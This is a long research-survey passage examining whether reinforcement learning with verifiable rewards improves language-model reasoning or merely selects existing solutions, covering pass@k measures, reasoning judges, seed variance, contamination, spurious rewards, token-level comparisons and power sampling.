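Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of lucky guessing in *Beyond Pass@k*. They used probability problems from the OMEGA collection, whose answers have only 30 distinct values in the test set. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem within 8,192 attempts. (They call it the base model, but it is instruction-tuned.) Guessing at random among the 30 values would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 attempts, so the perfect score is no evidence of reasoning.

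AIME problems have 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guesses at random would solve about 64% of them within 1,024 attempts at each. A language model doesn't spread its guesses evenly, so its success rate from guessing may be higher or lower. Yue and colleagues read the base model's rare correct answers and found sound solutions to nearly all the problems they checked, but they could check only about thirty.

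Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At a low τ, it measures breadth, or how many problems the model can sometimes solve, and at a high τ, it measures depth, or how many it solves reliably. Suppose model A solves every problem in half its attempts, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, and A has the higher pass@k for every larger k. Cover@0.2 is 100% for A and 50% for B, but Cover@0.8 is 0% for A and still 50% for B.

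Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

With k = 1, every τ has the same weight. With k = 1,024, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.5%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds rather than how often.

When the starting model could solve a problem, it usually did so in only a few of its attempts. Across five types of OMEGA problem that differed from the training problems, it solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths. After GRPO, these figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. On a harder version of the probability task, the starting model had the best pass@k at large k, but the share of problems it solved fell sharply when Dragoi and colleagues counted only those solved in at least 2.5% of attempts.

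Supporters of the selection view would expect all of this, since they already think training makes rare successes common. Cover@τ also doesn't measure the soundness of the reasoning, so a strict threshold excludes rare sound solutions along with lucky guesses. A threshold slightly above the rate of pure guessing would be fairer to the base model. The guessing rate is about 3% when there are 30 possible answers and close to zero for a program that must pass many tests.

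### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A more direct remedy is to check how the model reached its answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. Because reading every solution would take too long, they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 to judge each chain of thought several times. When a model had only a few correct answers to a problem and the judge rejected the reasoning behind all of them, they also read those solutions themselves.

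Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which the base model can't have seen in pretraining because the problems appeared later.

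The gap was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, perhaps because the base model could already solve those problems or had seen them, and there was no improvement on Minerva. The main finding therefore comes from 60 AIME problems and one pair of models. For programming, where a correct guess is unlikely, Wen and colleagues used ordinary pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most editions of a programming test at up to 1,024 attempts, though Wu and colleagues found that the lead disappeared on one edition at 2,048.

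Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, sound attempts tend to score above the group's average, and GRPO makes them more common. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are sound, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound attempts reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.34, and the average advantage is about +1.2 for a sound attempt and −0.5 for an unsound one.

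This process stops too early to remove all the flaws. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing more from a problem once every attempt at it ends in the right answer, so any remaining bad reasoning goes uncorrected. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 400 steps the model was solving most of the training problems almost every time. Yet for a typical problem in this group, the judge found the reasoning sound in only about 70% of the correct answers.

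### Testing the judge with damaged solutions

CoT-pass@k is only as good as its judge. In September 2026, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three judges, including the one that Wen and colleagues had used. They took 720 correct solutions to competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and a program damaged each one in four different ways. The judges accepted the following shares:

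| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Judge used by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

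A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning did not clearly change any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they did so less often when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning, even though this makes more of the solution wrong. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. The original judge accepted most of the wrong answers in both cases.

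In CoT-pass@k, the judge is given only attempts with correct answers, so a judge that checks for agreement will approve most of what a good model writes. Taşaltı and colleagues found that pass@64 exceeded CoT-pass@64 by 19.7 percentage points on average for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model, the two scores were identical on all four tests. Some of the remaining difference came from judges running out of tokens before reaching a verdict, rather than from flawed solutions.

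For newer models, then, CoT-pass@k adds little to pass@k. The audit's implications for the original finding are less clear. Wen and colleagues studied a Qwen2.5 model, for which judges do reject many solutions, and they agreed with the rejections they read. A single altered number is also a subtler error than the faulty reasoning of a model that guessed its answer. But a judge that misses small errors may have approved flawed solutions from either model, so the size of the gap on AIME is uncertain even if its direction is right.

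### A less varied model can still reason better

Even if every correct answer came from sound reasoning, a lower pass@k at large k wouldn't show that the trained model reasons worse. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Tsinghua paper: Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity*, one commenter argues that a trained model can be more capable and still score below the base model at large k because its attempts are too similar.

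Suppose there are five methods, and only one of them works for any given problem. The base model picks a method at random and carries it out correctly 10% of the time, so it solves any problem in 2% of its attempts and nearly every problem within 1,000 attempts. The trained model always uses the same method, which works for 60% of the problems, and carries it out correctly 90% of the time. It solves 54% of the problems on the first try but never more than 60%, however many attempts it makes. Now take a longer problem that requires this same method three times in a row. The trained model solves it in 73% of its attempts. The base model has to pick the right method and carry it out correctly each time, so it solves the problem in about one of 125,000 attempts.

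Another commenter replies that such gains run out. If training only makes the model do reliably what the base model already does occasionally, progress on long tasks must stop once every step is reliable. One response is that "occasionally" has no clear lower limit and that each round of training can build on the last.

The objection succeeds against the claim that a trained model reasons worse, but not against the narrower claim that it solves fewer different problems. The reply about running out is a prediction about how far training can go, and pass@k on a fixed set of problems can't test it. Longer problems are a better test of what a model can do by combining reliable steps. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's lead on long combinations of functions grew with the number of attempts, which a loss of variety would not cause.

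### Better answers or better formatting

A checking program can reward only an answer that it can find. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* separates formatting from reasoning by grading each solution in two ways. The strict grade requires a correct answer between the markers that the model learned to use in training, while the lenient grade accepts a correct answer without them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the results were:

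| Version of the model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After a short run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before reinforcement learning, with formatting features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The model's score more than tripled under strict grading but rose by about 3 percentage points under lenient grading, which is within the margin of error. Before training, the model had often found the right answer but had not put it where the grading program checked for it.

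The last row of the table comes from an experiment on the model's internal activity. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as the start of a new paragraph. They trained one autoencoder on the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Only about ten features changed much, and the ones that strengthened mostly marked arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and new steps.

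Adding these features to the starting model's activity, without any reinforcement learning, reproduced the whole effect of the short run. (The paper's abstract gives the recovered share as about 80%, but in its detailed results the altered model scores slightly above the trained one.) Longer training improved more than formatting. After another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, up from 30.0% before training in that comparison.

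The study also shows why the 29 grade-school problems described earlier looked newly solved after training. The researchers had the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choose the most probable next token, which gives one fixed answer per problem, and its answers to these 29 were wrong. When the same model sampled at random instead, 23.5% of single attempts were correct, and it solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts and all 29 within 64.

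A few worked examples in the prompt can produce much of the improvement that training does. On grade-school problems, they raised a starting model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the trained model without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, they produced only a little over a third of the gain from training.

The prompt can distort the starting score in other ways. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen base models do much worse with the official chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's question from the reply. A researcher who uses the template before and after training will underestimate the base model, and part of the measured gain may only make up for the drop the template caused.

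A score can also rise because a model stops leaving questions unanswered. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492 of them, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same (17.4% and 17.1%). Reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the drop in unanswered questions, because a version with only supervised fine-tuning left just 76.

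### Differences between runs

Many published gains are smaller than the variation between two runs of the same model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8.

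Scores vary by chance mainly because the tests are small. AIME has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score is about 8 points for a single run and less than 3 for an average of ten runs. Fewer runs may not be enough, since *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions.

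Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models that other teams had made from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging ten runs for each. Most were no better than the starting model. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3 scored 29.7% and the starting model 28.7%. DeepScaleR scored 37.0% and was the only one with robust gains across the tests. Reinforcement learning on base models gave clearer gains. Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% on MATH-500 and its base model 64.3%, but on the newer AIME 2025 they scored 8.8% and 8.7%.

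Pass@k can vary more across seeds than average accuracy does. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026 with three seeds. Average accuracy over eight attempts stayed between 33.3% and 35.8%, while pass@8 ranged from 53.3% to 66.7%, a difference of four problems. Studies that report a gain or loss of one or two AIME problems at large k therefore need repeated runs to distinguish the change from noise.

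Seeds also affect the training itself. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed and scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method in the study. The weakest run left out the required answer line in 41% of its replies, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may again explain part of the difference. Researchers have to repeat the training to detect this variation, because repeated tests of one trained model can't reveal it.

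### Unequal chances

Some comparisons give the trained model more chances than its base model. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts will solve it within eight attempts 94% of the time, so setting one model's pass@8 beside another's pass@1 can create a large gap between identical models. To remove such differences, Tu and colleagues retested published models with one checking program, similar prompts and the average of 32 single attempts:

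| Trained model | Test | Published score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | Minerva | 48.0% | 39.3% |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | AMC 2023 | 79.3% | 85.7% |

The retested score for Open-RS3 is close to the 29.7% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, which makes the published 46.7% look like the outlier. Other models scored slightly higher than their developers had reported, so the table is stronger evidence of how much scores depend on the set-up than of consistent exaggeration.

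A limit on response length can greatly affect a model's measured performance. Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit for Qwen3.5 models from about 16,000 tokens to about 65,000, and pass@64 on the English AIME 2026 problems rose from 40.0% to 96.7% without any change to the models. If reinforcement learning changes the length of a model's solutions, a tight limit will favour whichever version of the model finishes within it more often.

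### Test problems in the pretraining data

A model that saw a test during pretraining may remember the answers. To check for this, Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem and measured how often they continued it to the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58.0% of the MATH-500 problems but for none of the AIME 2025 problems, which are newer than the model. For a Llama model, the figures were 2.8% and 0%.

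AIME problems are harder, which might explain some of the drop. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Skill at mathematics doesn't help much with guessing the missing words of a question. Tu and colleagues also found that Qwen models weren't consistently better at completing factual questions, so they aren't simply better at finishing texts.

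Contamination can favour either side of the dispute. A base model that has partly memorised an answer may produce it once in several hundred attempts, which raises its pass@k without any reasoning. Reinforcement learning may then make the model produce that answer more reliably, which looks like better reasoning on the first try. Results on MATH-500 with Qwen models are therefore weak evidence for either view. The experiments on new strategies largely avoid this problem by using invented languages and renamed functions.

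### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Clay and colleagues found that a Qwen model could improve even with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports a larger effect, with random rewards raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the model also improved when rewarded for wrong answers. Llama models gained little from such rewards or got worse, and most of the Qwen gains disappeared on AIME 2025.

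One explanation is that GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4% in one update, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which works well on these problems.

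Memorisation may also explain the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a new test that no model could have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B also improved with incorrect rewards while comparable Llama and OLMo models didn't, and attributes the gains to memorised answers. However, the signs of memorisation were weaker in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

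*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that the drift from GRPO's limit is too small to teach a model anything, and that the problems used for training in its experiments were not in Qwen's pretraining data. It also reports gains on models from other families, which it attributes to the strength of the starting model. This resembles the explanation by Clay and colleagues that random rewards mainly strengthen a model's most common answers.

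*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that this explanation is incomplete. It trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, one from pretraining and one from midtraining, on the same responses with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed. The difference must therefore come from the checkpoints. The studies used different prompts, limits and models, and none of the explanations covers all the results.

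Whatever the explanation, a gain on MATH-500 after training a Qwen model isn't enough to show that the model learned from the correctness of its answers. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, and that difference is a better estimate of what correct rewards contributed than the total gain.

### What a sound comparison must report

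Tu and colleagues propose that studies of RLVR should, at minimum, give both models being compared the same number of attempts under the same sampling settings, and publish the full curve of scores against attempts with the spread over at least three seeds. For tests as small as AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds. They also recommend tuning the sampling settings for each model separately, which conflicts with using identical settings but avoids putting one model at a disadvantage. Reporting results both ways would resolve the conflict. The limit on response length should be high enough for both models to finish their answers.

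Accuracy should be reported with several other measurements. Tu and colleagues ask for the number of unanswered questions, the accuracy on questions that both models attempted, and a measure of how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy. They also require a search for test problems in the training data and at least one test that shows no sign of contamination. Grading answers both strictly and leniently would show how much of a gain comes from formatting. For Qwen models, a run with random rewards would also be a useful control.

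If a language model judges the reasoning, Taşaltı and colleagues want researchers to publish how the judge responds to deliberately damaged solutions that still reach the correct final answer. They also want the judge's score reported next to ordinary pass@k, at more than one token limit. To claim that training has added or removed solutions, researchers need to list the gains and losses for each problem and have the model retry the problems that seem to have changed. Shan Yang did this for 144 apparent discoveries in physics and confirmed only 3.5% of them.

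Two of the experiments described earlier avoid most of these problems. Chen Yang's test of several versions of one model on 3,000 new problems favours the selection view, while the rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, in which a program checked every step, favours the view that training builds new strategies.

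## Which words reinforcement learning changes

Scores on whole problems don't show where in a response an improvement arises, so several teams have compared which tokens a base model and its trained version rank as most likely at each point in the same text. If reinforcement learning mostly selects from what the base model can already do, the two models should agree nearly everywhere, and the base model should already give the trained model's choices a high probability. If training builds new strategies, the base model should give some of those choices a very low probability, or should almost never complete the solutions they form together. If earlier training determines what the rewards can add, the words that help should be those associated with good reasoning in the training text.

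### Most tokens stay the same

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. They measured how much the trained versions' predictions differed from the base model's at each token of the trained versions' answers to AIME problems. The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one from SimpleRL-Zoo. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions. Where the predictions clearly differed, the reinforcement-trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL-Zoo.

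Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in four pairs of smaller models. The base and trained models in each pair ranked different tokens first at about 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model's prediction was uncertain. The trained model's top token fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions.

These counts favour the selection view for single tokens, but they don't show whether the tokens that differ cause the gain in accuracy. Testing that requires an experiment that swaps those tokens.

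### Borrowing the trained model's choices

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. It used Qwen3-4B-Base, a version trained from it directly with GRPO, and the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. The researchers built a decoder, a procedure for choosing the next token, that draws on both models:

1. Both models read the problem and the response so far.
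2. The decoder compares the tokens that the two models consider most probable.
3. If the tokens are the same, the base model draws the next token at random from its own probabilities, as it normally would. If they differ, the decoder writes the trained model's token.
4. Both models read the lengthened response, and the steps repeat until the response ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

The trained model supplied about 4% of the mixed decoder's tokens. The mixed decoder's first-try accuracy was 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained model alone. It recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%.

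The high recovery rate is partly a result of this design. At the other 96% of positions, the trained model would have ranked the same token first, so its rankings effectively guide the whole response. If the base model always wrote its most probable token instead of sampling, the result would be identical to what the trained model writes under the same rule. Akgül and colleagues ran almost this experiment and matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, which was nearly certain in advance. Their control is more informative because it shows that the particular tokens matter. Accuracy did not improve when they inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens at the same positions.

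Meng and colleagues limited the number of token swaps and then let one model finish alone. An average of 38 tokens from the SimpleRL-Zoo version raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's level. Using 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy to about 8%. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the gain did not depend on a single token. Raising the base model to 44% took about 280 tokens from the stronger DAPO version.

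### Why a few tokens can matter so much

The base model continues the text from each borrowed token, so the 4% of tokens borrowed in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also changed what it wrote in the rest of the response. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as many as the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

One AIME problem is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one set of 67 pairs and another of 51. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, twice by answering 118, the sum of the two counts. In one mixed response, the text had just reached 118, and the base model's most probable next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's token was "Wait". The response then included a check, mostly written by the base model, for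 pairs that belonged to both sets. It found one, (0, 0), and gave the correct answer, 117.

In a response of this length, 4% of the tokens is about 250. Suppose only ten of them matter, and the base model would choose the right token 30% of the time at each of those points. It would get all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts. A trained model that chooses correctly 95% of the time at each point would get all ten right in about 60% of its attempts. As in the earlier example with three macros, the gains at single steps multiply. Changing a small number of words can therefore greatly change what a model can work out.

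But a changed word may have little to do with reasoning. The researchers examined 38 correct mixed responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% of the 9,099 changes were ordinary rewording, and another 12% affected mathematical formatting. Openings and pauses such as "Wait", together with the prefix "Re", made up only 2.6%. Meng and colleagues likewise note that many swapped tokens look interchangeable to a human reader but lead to different solutions. Some of the gain may come from moving the base model into a style of writing that accompanies careful work in its training text.

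### The opening words

All 1,920 mixed responses in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. To measure the effect of this word alone, the researchers made the base model start with it and then continue without help:

| Method | Accuracy with one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
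| Base model starting with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 35.0% |
| Base model starting with "Alright", then using its own most probable token where the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Mixed decoder | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

One word recovered about 35% of the gain. This figure is rough because a slightly longer version of the same opening recovered only half as much, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6), more than half the total gain. Most of that increase came from using the trained model's tokens, since the base model's most likely tokens at the same positions added only 1.5 points.

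Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found a larger effect. They searched for the two-token opening that made a model's answers agree most often, without checking which answers were correct. For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. In their own training runs, reinforcement learning increased the frequency of these openings from 14% to 65% for Olmo and from 4% to 58% for Qwen.

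The openings also helped on AIME 2024, where Qwen3-14B reached about the level of its trained version. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found a smaller effect, possibly because it used a smaller model, limited responses to 8,192 tokens instead of 31,744, or had a larger gain from training to recover. The share of the gain that comes from the opening evidently varies widely between set-ups.

Wang and colleagues also traced the effect to Olmo's midtraining data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning examples. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of these data and repeated the midtraining. When responses had to begin with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data was correct only 2.4% of the time. The model trained on the edited data was correct 37.2% of the time, close to the 38.3% for "Okay". This is strong evidence that earlier training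 shapes what the rewards can bring out, because editing the data created a reasoning cue before any reinforcement learning.

### Knowing when to check

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that a base model did not improve when it was made to write "Wait" more often, as trained models do. The base model used the word 0.3 times per response, and the trained model used it about 5.7 times. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model was about to start a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's top five tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

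A forced pause can interrupt reasoning that was on track. The trained model apparently gains from checking where a check is needed, and also from many changes unrelated to checking. The experiment tested only simple rules, and a learned rule might do better.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of timing more directly in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences of a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types of behaviour, such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction that brings out the behaviour when added to the base model's internal activity. In the resulting hybrid, the base model wrote the response, and whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activity determined which behaviour to bring out.

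For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models on mathematics tests, although the researchers adjusted only 5% to 12% of the tokens. When they chose the type of behaviour at random, the hybrids closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two pairs tested. The paper reports 11% for models trained by imitation, but its detailed results give that figure only when they include a fifth model that had both kinds of training. For the four models trained only by imitation, they give about 8.5%.

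Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones. This agrees with the selection view, including its claim about distillation. But the hybrids needed the trained model to decide when to act, and the researchers tuned the added directions to predict the trained model's tokens. For the two largest reinforcement-trained models, the hybrids closed only about half of the gap on the harder mathematics sets, so timing may not explain everything these models learned. The low recovery for distilled models might also reflect a weakness in the method.

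Learning when to use a method can change which problems a model solves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training shifts how often models use each strategy. Its theory gives conditions under which such a shift widens or narrows coverage.

### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpened a base model, it should be possible to get the same improvement without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this with power sampling. Like the rule tested in the chess study, it raises probabilities to a power α and rescales them, but it does this for each complete response x:

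p_sharp(x) = p_base(x)^α / (sum of p_base(x′)^α over all responses x′)

With α = 4, the value they used, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, whereas power sampling sharpens the distribution over complete responses. Suppose that a response can start with A, which leads to one solution with a probability of 40%, or with B, which leads to three solutions with a probability of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the first token, as a lower temperature can do, raises B's share from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions, as power sampling can do, gives A 0.16 and B 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A's share rises from 40% to 57%. Power sampling favours a first step that leads to one very probable solution over a step that leads to several less probable ones.

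Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens, returns to a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. The algorithm then keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. After ten rounds, it moves on to the next block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

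On MATH-500, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a version trained with GRPO. But lowering the temperature alone raised it to 69.0%, so most of the improvement did not require power sampling.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* repeated the test with two Qwen3 base models and compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature of 0.6, as well as with always choosing the most probable token:

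| Test and model | Ordinary sampling | Most probable token | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 4B | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, 8B | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| AIME 2024, 4B | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, 8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, 4B | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, 8B | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

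Power sampling helped a little on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. This counts against the claim that reinforcement learning only makes a base model's probable responses more probable.

The test isn't clean, because the algorithm may not have sharpened the model properly. On AIME, it raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, showed that such algorithms don't reach their target distribution with realistic amounts of computing. Keeping the most probable of several partial responses reproduced most of the benefit. When they fine-tuned a model to approach the target more closely, the gains were still unreliable. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, add that power sampling can make correct responses more probable overall but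 still worsen results that depend on combining several responses, because it concentrates on a few dominant paths.

Even a perfect version would test only one kind of sharpening, because power sampling doesn't use information about which answers are right. If a model's most probable wrong solution is three times as probable as its most probable correct one, a power of 4 makes it 81 times as probable. Reinforcement learning favours the correct solution, however improbable it was, if the model produces it during training. The failure on AIME is therefore compatible with the view that training selects correct solutions from among those the base model can already write.

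Akgül and colleagues offer evidence for that version of the selection view. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, grades 20 attempts by the base model at each of 50 problems, then trains a small add-on to the model to favour tokens from correct attempts and avoid tokens from wrong ones, but only at points where the base model was uncertain. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 50.2% at an estimated cost of $4, while GRPO reached 49.6% at an estimated cost of $200. The method uses correctness rewards and GRPO's formula for the advantage, although they call it free of reinforcement learning. The result shows that training on a fixed set of the base model's own attempts can produce much of the first-try gain. Some of the comparisons look unreliable. One reinforcement-trained model beat its base model by 23 points on MATH-500 but scored only 5.0% on AMC 2023, where the base model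 scored 21.6%, which suggests a problem with formatting or response length.

### What the mixed decoder solves with more attempts

The trained model's choices might be useful even where the trained model itself has lost variety. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared the share of AIME problems that each method solved within 256 attempts:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.6% | 68.3% |
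| Trained model | 61.4% | 66.8% |
| Mixed decoder | 67.5% | 72.5% |

For the 4B model, the mixed decoder's lead over the trained model has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, and the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Access to two models doesn't alone explain the advantage. When the researchers had the trained model write 92% of the responses in full and the base model write the rest, first-try accuracy matched the mixed decoder's, but only 61.5% of the problems were solved within 256 attempts.

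This supports the earlier objection that a trained model's own coverage can understate what it has learned. It doesn't show that the extra solutions were new, because the base model might also find them with more attempts. The comparison also matches the number of attempts but not the computing time, since the mixed decoder runs both models at every token.

All these experiments used small models, and the tests of openings and of "Wait" covered only the 4B model. The limit of 8,192 tokens is another weakness. The trained model's responses averaged about 6,500 tokens, so it probably reached the limit on some problems before finishing. Taşaltı and colleagues found that a higher limit can more than double the share of AIME problems a model solves, so the recovery rates could also be different with a higher limit.

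### Looking for changes inside the model

Training might change a model's internal processing while leaving its words nearly the same, or the reverse. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* looked for internal changes at 13 points during the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small instruction-tuned model. The researchers inserted arithmetic mistakes into correct solutions to grade-school problems, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to detect the mistakes.

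On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 across the 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. Another probe, used to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the intermediate steps. The researchers conclude that training changed how the model gave its answers, not how it represented errors in reasoning.

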